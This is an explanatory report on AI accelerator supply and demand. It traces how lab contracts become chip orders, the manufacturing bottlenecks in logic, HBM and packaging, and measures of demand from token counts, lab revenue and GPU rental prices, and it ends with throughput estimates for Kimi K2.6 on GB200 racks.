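# Can chip supply keep up with AI? Demand signals, order books and manufacturing limits

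## How the use of AI becomes an order for chips

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of artificial intelligence much faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips are the main American examples. AI companies install them by the thousand in data centres and call the resulting computing power "compute". A company that wants to train a larger model or serve more users usually needs more compute, so growth in AI leads to orders for accelerators, after some delay and through several contracts. A few manufacturers, most of them in East Asia, fill those orders.

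### Why training and inference both need accelerators

During training, computers process a large body of text, code or images and adjust the model's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until its predictions improve. Inference is the use of the finished model. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* defines it as "running trained AI models to generate responses, reasoning, and actions".

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about as long as a word or part of a word. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes how AI developers charge business customers per million tokens, while chatbot users typically pay a monthly subscription. Subscribers' questions also use tokens, but asking more of them does not raise the bill.

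Training and inference both consist largely of matrix multiplication, the multiplying of large grids of numbers. The small sums within each multiplication don't depend on each other, so a chip with thousands of cores can do them at the same time. Carpinelli and colleagues put the gain over an ordinary processor at several orders of magnitude. Training performs these multiplications over a whole body of data for weeks or months, then stops. Inference performs far fewer for each token, but it does so for every answer to every user, so the compute it needs grows with the number of users and the length of the model's output.

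AI models have become more capable as they have used more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in February 2025 that extra compute helps both in training and when a model "thinks" for longer before it answers. Huang has a commercial interest in this claim because Nvidia sells the chips. Algorithms and data also improved over the same years, so compute accounts for only part of the progress.

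### From a lab's contract to a designer's order

Suppose that a frontier lab, a company that develops the most capable models, expects to need 100,000 more accelerators next year. It will probably rent them from a cloud company instead of buying them. Carpinelli and colleagues note that several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, own no large data centres and rent computing in this way. Small customers pay a published price per GPU-hour, but a lab on this scale negotiates a contract that sets a minimum spend and reserves capacity for it. This contract is the first written commitment in the chain. The lab owes the minimum even if fewer users turn up than it expected, while the cloud company bears the risk that the lab runs out of money. The contract stays in the cloud company's order book until the company delivers the service.

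When a developer rents chips, they can easily be counted twice, once for their owner and once for their user. Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres, for example, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

The cloud company in this example is likely to be a hyperscaler, one of the firms that run very large data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The hyperscaler issues purchase orders for servers and records their cost as capital expenditure when they arrive. It pays early and earns the money back over years of rent. If the lab's contract is shorter than the life of the chips, the hyperscaler bears the risk that no later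 customer will pay a good price for them.

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which began shipping in late 2024, often come in racks of 72. Epoch AI collected analysts' estimates of the price, which range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million per rack. An order for 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks and cost between $3.6 billion and $4.9 billion, not including the building and most of the power and cooling equipment. The hyperscaler may pay some of this to other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro, which appear to assemble most Nvidia servers.

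Google designs the overall architecture of its TPUs, and Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders. Google in effect buys its own chips from Broadcom, so anyone tracing orders through company accounts will not find unfinished TPUs on Google's balance sheet.

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It designs the accelerator, which takes a year or longer according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, and then orders what it needs from other companies. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the calculating part of the chip. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins the parts together. Nearly all the world's AI chips pass through TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Chipmakers buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits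 on silicon from a single Dutch company, ASML.

The chip designer makes purchase commitments to its suppliers well ahead of its own sales and reports their total in its quarterly accounts. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*, from February 2026, mentions inventory and capacity for demand "beyond the next several quarters". By November, the company's commitments had risen to $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

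A designer that orders too many chips, or the wrong ones, takes the loss. In April 2025 the US government restricted exports of the H20, a weaker GPU that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Epoch AI estimates that this represented roughly 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which had already used up wafers, memory and packaging.

The suppliers bear risk for longer, because a factory outlasts any one order for chips. The designer can reduce some of that risk by making a multiyear commitment, sometimes paying part of the money in advance.

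Nvidia has begun to take on some of its customers' credit risk. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* lists credit support of up to $105 billion tied to an OpenAI campus in Ohio. Under such a guarantee, Nvidia could lose money on chips it has already sold if a lab fails to pay. The contracts along the chain are therefore not independent evidence that demand is sound, and several may depend on the same few labs.

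### Logic, memory and packaging

An accelerator has three main parts or processes behind it, and the buyer of a finished chip needs all of them.

The logic does the calculating. TSMC prints it on wafers, thin discs of silicon 300 millimetres across, and each wafer yields dozens of usable pieces, or dies. In Epoch AI's component model, typically 50% to 85% of dies pass testing on the most advanced processes, and the share falls as dies get larger.

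High-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds the numbers that the logic works on. Manufacturers stack the memory chips and place them right beside the logic so that its cores spend less time idle, waiting for data. The amount of HBM per accelerator has climbed quickly, from 80 gigabytes in Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, to 288 gigabytes in the B300 of 2025.

Packaging joins the logic dies and the memory stacks. TSMC's process, CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), places both on an interposer, a shared layer of very fine wiring, and mounts that on a base called the substrate, which connects the package to the rest of the server. A failure at this stage is expensive because it can scrap a good die and good memory along with the package. Epoch AI assumes that 95% to 99% of packages succeed in the mature version of CoWoS and somewhat fewer in the version that Blackwell uses.

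No amount of one part makes up for a lack of another. Leaving packaging failures aside, output follows a simple rule:

*accelerators completed = the smallest of (logic dies ÷ dies per accelerator), (HBM ÷ HBM per accelerator) and (packaging slots)*

If a designer has enough logic for 1.2 million accelerators, packaging slots for 1.1 million and memory for 900,000, it can complete only 900,000. Memory limits output, so another wafer from TSMC would add nothing that quarter, and the spare logic stays in inventory. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, of which $8.8 billion was unfinished work. Epoch AI assumes that about 30% of the unfinished GPUs had their logic but had not yet entered packaging. It bases that share on typical production times because Nvidia does not publish it.

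IFP, a think tank in Washington, applied the same reasoning to US export policy. Nvidia's older H200 and newer B200 use the same type of memory stack. An H200 has 141 gigabytes and a B200 has 192, so the memory in four H200s is roughly enough for three B200s. IFP calculated that if memory makers cannot produce any more, every 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, since memory makers can expand given enough time. The ratio would also be different if packaging or logic were scarcer than memory.

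Such shortages are harder to get around because there are few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) found in a study of supply-chain concentration that one firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that accelerators need and three firms make essentially all HBM. Akimitsu argues that the danger is losing an input, not paying more for it, because each input is only a small part of the final product's cost. That is roughly right for the buyer of a chip. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI gives as a usual price for HBM, a B200 contains $1,900 to $3,800 of memory, and Huang said in 2024 that the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. Price matters more to the chip's designer, since HBM made up about 60% of all spending on accelerator components in 2025. Memory prices have since risen by more than Nvidia expected, according to remarks by its finance chief, Colette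 Kress, reported in Manufacturing Dive.

### Weeks to make a chip, years to add capacity

Once the capacity exists, production is fairly quick. In Epoch AI's component model, the logic wafer is finished about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold (range 8 to 14), and packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale (range 6 to 10). HBM is also needed about 8 weeks before the sale, because the memory has to be on hand when packaging starts, but its range extends to 16 weeks.

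For a chip that Nvidia sells on 30 June, TSMC finishes the wafer around 21 April, 10 weeks earlier. Testing and cutting take about two weeks. Packaging starts around 5 May, followed by final assembly and more tests. Epoch AI starts counting when the wafer is complete, so the 10 weeks exclude the time needed to make it. The figures are typical durations from industry publications, not measurements of particular chips, and Epoch AI's FAQ gives 12 weeks for logic instead of 10. With either number, most of the parts in one quarter's sales date from the quarter before.

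A delivered chip still needs a building, cooling and a power connection before anyone can use it. Huang has described land, power and the building shell as "often two to three years out", according to SiliconANGLE.

New manufacturing capacity takes similarly long to add. A new chip factory takes years to build and equip, and even expanding an existing site is slow. Adding capacity also takes time for the simpler parts of an accelerator, such as substrates. In November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement under which Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, would raise the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Kinsus expects to begin production in the second half of 2027 and aims to have the added capacity in the third quarter of 2028, nearly two years after the announcement.

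A chip designer can respond to a rise in demand within a few months if it has already booked spare manufacturing capacity. Otherwise, it has to wait for new capacity to be built or outbid another customer for existing capacity.

### Stock, flow and the H100-equivalent

The compute stock is all the computing power that exists at a given moment, and the compute flow is what manufacturers add to it over a period such as a quarter. A lab whose needs stay level from one year to the next still uses its whole stock but orders only replacement chips.

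Different accelerators are usually added up in a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. (Eight-bit numbers are a compact, low-precision format that AI developers now use widely.) One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100e.

A hypothetical cloud company with 500,000 H100s has a stock of 500,000 H100e. If it receives 100,000 TPUv7s over one quarter, the flow for that quarter is 230,000 H100e and the stock rises to 730,000 H100e, although the company owns only 600,000 chips. Computing power and chip counts also grow at different rates in real shipments. Epoch AI's *AI chips* records that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before, but their combined computing power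 doubled to 2 million H100e because the newer chips were more powerful. Those shipments are a flow; for the stock, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a worldwide total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026.

H100e is a theoretical measure that leaves out the speed of a chip's memory and of its connections to other chips, both of which affect how many tokens it can produce. Epoch AI's totals also include chips that owners have retired, though this probably matters little so far because the great majority of the stock is only a few years old. The totals count chips from delivery, whether or not anyone has switched them on, which could matter more where data centres run late.

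### What the evidence has to settle

Kress expects Nvidia's supply to fall short of demand until at least the end of the company's fiscal year in early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. A chip seller uses "demand" to mean the orders it has and the orders it expects. But companies have to decide now how much capacity to build for 2028, before anyone knows how many tokens people will want that year or what they will pay for them. It is also unclear how much of the ordered capacity customers will use, and how much of it manufacturers and builders can finish in time.

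## Usage, revenue and rental prices as measures of demand

Unlike demand in 2028, current demand can be measured, using token counts, companies' sales and GPU rental prices. These measures imply different growth rates.

### Token counts

Google is probably the world's largest producer of tokens, mainly because it places AI-written summaries in its search results. By May 2026 it put its own total at 1.2 billion tokens per second across all its platforms, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). Exponential View, a technology newsletter and research firm, estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter. A quarter of 91 days has about 7.9 million seconds, so this comes to

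*40 quadrillion ÷ 7.9 million ≈ 5 billion tokens per second*

or roughly four times Google's traffic. Both figures had been growing about tenfold a year. They are not fully independent, since Google's tokens presumably make up about a quarter of the worldwide total.

A newer but narrower count suggests slower growth. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API (application programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model) handled nearly 32 billion tokens per minute in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 530 million per second, and 40% more than three months earlier. This quarterly rate compounds to about 3.8 times a year, whereas tenfold growth requires 78% a quarter. The API figure excludes Search and Google's own apps, so the company's total may have grown at a different rate.

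A single company can use AI very heavily. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 23.5 million each per day, but that was only about half a percent of the worldwide estimate.

These counts combine tokens that differ greatly in cost. A model reads its input many tokens at a time but writes its output one token at a time, so providers charge more for output. Companies often publish only the total. Epoch AI assumes that Google's typical request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At that ratio, 1.2 billion tokens per second would include about 130 million output tokens. At the ratio typical of coding agents, 25,000 input tokens per 1,000 output tokens, the same total would include only 46 million. A count can therefore grow quickly because users attach longer documents or because an agent rereads the same files at every step.

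The size of the model matters as well. In spring 2026 a million output tokens cost $4 from Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and $30 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Part of that gap is probably OpenAI's profit margin, but Epoch AI guesses that Kimi is also significantly smaller. When users move to smaller models, the number of tokens can rise much faster than the need for chips.

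Some usage might disappear if prices rose. People who see an AI summary above their search results did not ask for it and pay nothing for it. Subscribers on a flat monthly fee have no reason to economise until they reach a limit. Employers can also inflate usage by treating token use as a sign of productivity, which gives staff a reason to keep agents running whether or not the results are useful. A company's total token count does not separate useful work from the rest.

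### What software engineers might use

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers who use AI daily would need if they all used it as intensively as people at Meta or Apple. It put the number of daily users at 14.1 million, based on about 30 million software engineers worldwide and a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which about 47% of developers said they used AI daily.

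Meta's 23.5 million tokens per employee per day include about 1 million output tokens, assuming 25 input tokens for every output token. At Apple, some engineers may reportedly use up to $300 of tokens per day. This would buy around 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7, with the input that goes with them, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6.

| Intensity of use | Output tokens per engineer per day | All daily users, per day | All daily users, per second |
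|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's average | 1 million | 14 trillion | 160 million |
| Apple's ceiling, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 million | 70 trillion | 820 million |
| Apple's ceiling, Kimi K2.6 | 25 million | 350 trillion | 4.1 billion |

Epoch AI rounded the range to 200 million–4 billion tokens per second. It compared this range and the tenfold growth in token counts with an estimate of what existing chips can produce, and concluded that demand was probably growing faster than supply.

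Most of the uncertainty comes from the intensity of use, which varies by a factor of 25 in the table. Estimates of the number of engineers range only from 20 million to 50 million. The 47% figure is a year and a half old and probably too low.

The top of the range is hard to believe as an estimate of demand at current prices. An engineer who spent $300 on tokens each working day would cost an employer $75,000 over a 250-day year, and 14.1 million such engineers would cost $1.06 trillion. That is about eight times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in autumn 2026. Apple's $300 is also a ceiling, so it is weak evidence of what an average engineer there uses. The last row assumes that engineers who switch to a much cheaper model keep spending as much as before.

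Meta's average is a better guide, but it includes employees who write no software, so Meta's engineers probably use more than the average. The ratio of input to output tokens is also a guess. If Meta's agents read 128 tokens for every one they write, which can happen in long coding sessions, the same 60 trillion tokens include only about 180,000 output tokens per person per day.

At the Meta row's rate of 23.5 million tokens a day each, input included, 14.1 million engineers would use 3.8 billion tokens per second, three quarters of Exponential View's worldwide estimate for every provider and purpose. Since Google alone accounted for about another quarter, most engineers who used AI daily must have been using far less than Meta's staff. The 3.8 billion figure is best read as what engineers would use if the rest of the profession caught up with Meta. It doesn't show how soon employers would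 think that much use worth paying for.

### What customers pay

Revenue is better evidence than token counts that people value what they use, because they have paid for it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). It reached $47 billion in May (Fortune, 2026) and had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) puts it at about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October.

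Annualised revenue grew unevenly. It more than tripled in the first three months of the year, rose by no more than about 9% over August and September combined, and then rose 14% in October.

Annualised revenue, or run rate, is a projection from a short period. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days' usage fees by 13, then adds one month's subscriptions multiplied by 12. An extra $100 million of usage in one 28-day window therefore adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, whether or not the customers come back. Anthropic warns investors that nobody outside the company has verified the figure, that holidays can affect it and that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.

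Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and about twelve times the $1.38 billion recorded a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Much of the growth came from existing customers. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which by the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Over the same year, the number of customers paying at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900.

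OpenAI has grown more slowly. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times that of a year earlier and nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* says that OpenAI gave investors this figure and that it followed a period of slower growth.

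OpenAI had also cut its prices aggressively, so usage must have grown by more than revenue. If the average price fell by 20%, for example, a 50% rise in revenue would mean customers bought almost 90% more.

Lower prices could also mean that labs are selling tokens for less than they cost. OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the quarter, spending about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue. Much of that spending went on research and other costs that do not depend on how many tokens it sells. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on tokens. If so, most paying users cover the cost of serving them.

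The cloud companies' sales are weaker evidence of demand because they partly count the labs' spending a second time. Kanchwala reports in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion in the third quarter. Google and Amazon both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Ehsan points out that some of the money they invest returns to them as cloud spending, which makes it hard to tell how much of that demand would exist without the investment.

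### Signs of slower uptake

OpenAI's revenue growth appears to have stopped in the autumn. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below its hopes. Insiders said customers had not increased their spending, and largely blamed the poor reception of the company's newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI points instead to its advertising and cybersecurity businesses, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

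A plateau at one lab need not mean a plateau in demand, since customers can switch to a competitor. Anthropic had its own slow quarter while OpenAI was growing quickly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called Anthropic's 45% growth in the third quarter "not good growth". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he attributes the slow quarter to models that users disliked, stronger competition and possibly a seasonal dip. Writing before Anthropic published its October figure, he expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, and October's 14% rise is consistent with that.

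Adding the two companies' revenue together removes the effect of customers switching between them. If OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout October, the combined figure rose from $121 billion to $131 billion, or about 8%. At that pace it would grow about 2.6 times in a year. This estimate rests on one month of data, and both companies may have lost customers to other labs. Still, 2.6 times a year is much slower than the tenfold growth of token counts, and a chipmaker planning capacity for 2028 would get very different results from the two rates.

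Demand for compute can be very high even when adoption is low. Adoption surveys measure how widely people use AI, which can change slowly while the amount they use changes fast. More than half of software developers, who are some of the heaviest users, did not use AI every day in mid-2025. Surveys that ask businesses whether they use AI also count a firm with one chatbot subscription the same as a firm with thousands of coding agents. About 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $10 million over the past year, but so few firms would barely affect a survey's results.

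Surveys of profits address a different risk, which is that customers may cut back if the tokens they buy do not raise their earnings. A company can buy tokens for a year or two before it finds out, so part of its current spending reflects hope. Most of Anthropic's large customers pay for what they use, so they can cut their use within weeks. Ehsan makes the same point about Anthropic's revenue, which "can drop as fast as it rose".

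### Usage limits and withdrawn products

Sales and token counts include only the requests that a company served. In late March 2026 some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached a five-hour usage limit within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began to close Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding assistant Codex each week rose to four million.

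Some of these steps would make sense even if chips were plentiful. Lennart Heim, a researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that serving someone who uses AI ten times as heavily costs the provider roughly ten times as much. A $20 subscription can therefore cost more to serve than it brings in. Agents make this worse because they use more computing power than other products, as Anthropic acknowledges in the filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A limit on flat-rate use may simply push heavy users to pay by the token. OpenAI may likewise have closed Sora because the product earned too little.

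The peak-hour rule is harder to explain without a shortage. A provider has reason to set different rules for different hours if its chips are fully used in the afternoon and partly idle at night, but not if it only wants heavy users to pay more.

Heim expected companies to raise prices eventually but thought they preferred to limit use for the moment, "so everybody gets the experience". As long as companies limit use instead of raising prices, subscription and token prices are a poor measure of scarcity. The prices cloud companies charge to rent out chips are more informative.

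### Rental prices

In a shortage, buyers want more at the going price than sellers can supply, so if sellers can change the price, it rises until some buyers give up or use less. A rising rent for the same chip is therefore the best single sign that demand is growing faster than supply. An hour on an H100 is the same product whether the renter uses it to train a model or to answer questions, so its price reflects all of these uses without assumptions about model size or the mix of tokens. It also reflects demand from customers who went without, which token counts leave out.

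Rental prices for older AI chips should normally fall as newer chips improve. According to Epoch AI, AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective per year, so the owner of a year-old chip would have to charge about 23% less to match the cost of computing on a new one. But GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Costs explain little of the rise for chips already in use, because their owners had already paid for the chips and memory. Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause, because both were adding compute faster than the industry as a whole.

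Estimates of GPU rental prices in late 2026 depend on whether they use transactions or advertised prices. In mid-October, an index of transactions at neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialise in GPU rental, stood at $2.74 per H100-hour. The median advertised price was $3.53, from 36 listings by 34 providers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). This 29% gap is about as large as the whole rise in early 2026, so comparing an advertised price from one date with a transaction price from another could falsely suggest a shortage or hide a real one.

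Newer chips cost considerably more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 on 28 November. Prices for two older chips, the H100 and the H200, rose that week. The B200 and B300 are similar chips, so opposite moves of about 5% in one week look more like noise in a thin market than a change in demand. The B200's price was about 3.5 times the H100's transaction price in October, although its peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.3 times as high. Renters may value the B200's larger memory, but the two prices are also measured differently.

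None of these readings shows the steep fall that a surplus would cause. The H100 dates from 2022 and would be among the first chips to lose customers if newer ones were easy to get.

Most compute is rented under long contracts, which hide changes in the market. Suppose that a cloud company rents out 90% of its chips for three years at $2 an hour and the rest by the hour at $3. Its average price is $2.10. If the hourly price then halves to $1.50, the average falls only to $1.95, and the company's revenue drops by 7%. The hourly price can also mislead, because in a shortage it is well above what most users pay.

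Contracts can also hide falling use. Some of Anthropic's agreements set minimum payments, according to EconoTimes, so the cloud companies would keep collecting rent for some time if demand for Claude dropped. The hourly rental price would probably fall first, as labs tried to rent out computing capacity they did not need.

Anthropic's accounts contain some of the best evidence on this difference in price. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which the company says "currently costs significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. That was about 29% of its revenue and one of the main reasons for its operating loss. A company does not usually pay such a premium if it can easily wait. Still, Anthropic did find that much compute at short notice, so capacity was available to a customer willing to outbid others. It may also have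 underestimated its growth when it signed the longer contracts.

Anthropic's agreement to rent the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, also looks expensive. If the whole sum paid for Colossus 1 alone, which has about 300,000 H100e, the price would be about $5.70 per H100e-hour, twice the October transaction price for an H100. The true price is lower, and how much lower depends on how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic gets.

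Better data on contracts would help. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes data that separates hourly B200 rentals from one-year and two-year contracts. If a two-year contract costs much less per hour than immediate access, the market probably expects compute to become cheaper, through new supply or better chips. If the two cost nearly the same, renters expect the shortage to last. Even then, the number of missing chips can't be worked out from prices alone. A 30% price rise may close a large gap between supply and demand if users cut back readily, but only a small one if they don't.

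### Training and research

Labs also use compute for research and development, which includes training runs and the many experiments that precede them. Heim told Scientific American that, according to recent reports, this work uses something like 60% of their compute. The rest serves users.

Labs also use compute for research, which weakens the link between tokens and chips. Suppose a lab uses 60 units of compute for research and 40 to serve customers. If its customers want ten times as many tokens, and neither the models nor the chips become more efficient, it needs 400 units for serving and still 60 for research. Its total need for compute grows only 4.6 times, from 100 units to 460. The lab can also move chips from research to serving for a while, though this slows progress on its next model. Serving peaks when most users are awake, so some of the chips used for it can run training at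 night.

Investors pay for part of this research. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI's revenue was about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third. If the first quarter matched the second, and the fourth reaches the $12.5 billion implied by the company's annualised figure, revenue for the year will be about $36 billion. Even if OpenAI spent all of that on compute, it would need about $14 billion from elsewhere. In late 2026 the company was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Landymore. A lab in that position may have to order fewer chips even while its customers use more tokens.

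Token counts also leave out AI that does not produce text. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's AI compute ran recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the accelerators these systems need out of its advertising income, so this demand depends much less on chatbot subscriptions.

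## Engineering models: how much work the installed chips can do

A cloud company needs to know how many tokens a chip can produce before it can turn a token count into a chip order. That output depends on the AI model, the length of each request and the number of users who share the chip. In May 2026 Epoch AI used hardware specifications to estimate it for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, the versions of Blackwell that come in racks of 72. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, enough for 27,000 and 21,000 racks respectively.

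Epoch AI assumed that every rack served Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on its own index, and that each user received at least 35 output tokens per second, roughly the speed at which Moonshot serves the model. It considered requests with 8,000, 25,000 and 128,000 input tokens, each producing 1,000 output tokens. The shortest is close to the average request on OpenRouter, which passes requests to many models. The middle length is typical of coding agents, and the longest represents an agent late in a long session.

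### Prefill and decode

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes all the input tokens at once and stores intermediate results for each in the "KV cache" (keys and values) so it doesn't have to recompute them. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips fetch the model's weights, its internal numbers, from HBM, along with the whole cache for that request.

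Both stages involve calculating and moving data. The chips can do these at the same time, for example by loading the weights for one layer of the model while they calculate the layer before. Epoch AI therefore counts only the slower of the two:

*time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)*

Each weight that the model uses costs one multiplication and one addition per token. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, which makes 64 billion operations. Attention, the step that relates a token to the text before it, adds more:

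*attention operations per token = 2 × (key size + value size) × context length × heads × layers*

Keys and values are the lists of numbers held in the cache, heads are comparisons the model makes in parallel, and layers are its successive stages. The attention work per token rises with the length of the text, so the total for a whole input rises with the square of its length.

### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

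A GB200 rack can perform 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and move 576 terabytes per second to and from its HBM. Applying the model's weights to one user's 8,000 input tokens takes 512 trillion operations, or 0.71 milliseconds (ms) of the rack's time, and attention brings the total to about 1 ms. The rack also has to read the weights, which occupy 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. This takes 0.87 ms no matter how many users share the rack, and writing each user's cache adds only 0.0005 ms. Calculation time grows with each user, so once a few users share the rack, calculation limits the speed of prefill.

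In decode, by contrast, the rack rereads the same 500 gigabytes of weights for each output token, which takes 868 ms for a thousand tokens. Reading one user's cache of about 300 megabytes at every step adds only 0.5 ms over the whole answer, and the calculations also take about 0.5 ms. A rack with few users therefore spends nearly all its time fetching weights.

The remedy is to serve many users together. One reading of the weights can produce the next token for all of them, so with 870 users each token bears only a thousandth of a millisecond of that cost. Providers can also begin the next group's prefill while decode is waiting for memory, a technique called chunked prefill. The time in which *B* users each get their 1,000 tokens is then

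*cycle time = the larger of 1.5 × B ms (calculation) and 869 + 0.5 × B ms (data movement)*

| Users | Calculation | Data movement | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 600 ms | 1,069 ms | 374,000 | 935 |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,304 ms | 667,000 | 766 |
| 1,740 | 2,610 ms | 1,739 ms | 667,000 | 383 |

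The two times are equal at about 870 users. Beyond that point the rack has no idle computing power, so extra users slow everyone down without adding to total output.

Epoch AI gives two different times for the decode calculation, 0.3 ms and 0.5 ms per user. The table uses 0.5 ms; with 0.3 ms, output would stop rising at about 1,090 users and 770,000 tokens per second. Epoch AI also gives two figures for the rack's ideal output, 610,000 and 640,000 tokens per second, both a little below the 667,000 that follows from its rounded formula.

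Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each correct guess saves a reading of the weights. For a given number of users, this roughly triples decode speed but raises total output by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, because prefill gets no faster. The rack reaches its maximum output with fewer users, but that maximum stays the same because it depends on how fast the chips can calculate.

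### From one rack to all of them

Real racks do not reach their specified speeds, because chips wait for data from one another and software wastes some of their time. Epoch AI corrected for this using InferenceX, a benchmark that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis describes in *About InferenceX* as vendor neutral and reproducible. From 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6, Epoch AI estimated that chips achieve 65% of their specified computing speed and 30% of their specified memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per token. It could estimate the three separately because they matter in different conditions. For instance, the fixed delay has the most effect when few users share the chips.

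These corrections reduce the rack's output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. Nearly all of the reduction comes from running calculations at 65% of the specified speed, as expected when calculation limits the rack's output. The 870-user threshold applies only to an ideal rack. At 30% of the specified memory speed, each reading of the weights takes 2.9 ms, so the rack needs more users to share each reading.

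The figure of 400,000 tokens per second is also an extrapolation. The largest Kimi runs on InferenceX used far fewer than the 72 chips in a full rack, and Epoch AI's uncorrected formulas overestimated the benchmark results fivefold on average. The error was smaller at high output, so the correction here is milder. If a full rack also fell short of the uncorrected estimate by a factor of five, it would produce only about 130,000 tokens per second.

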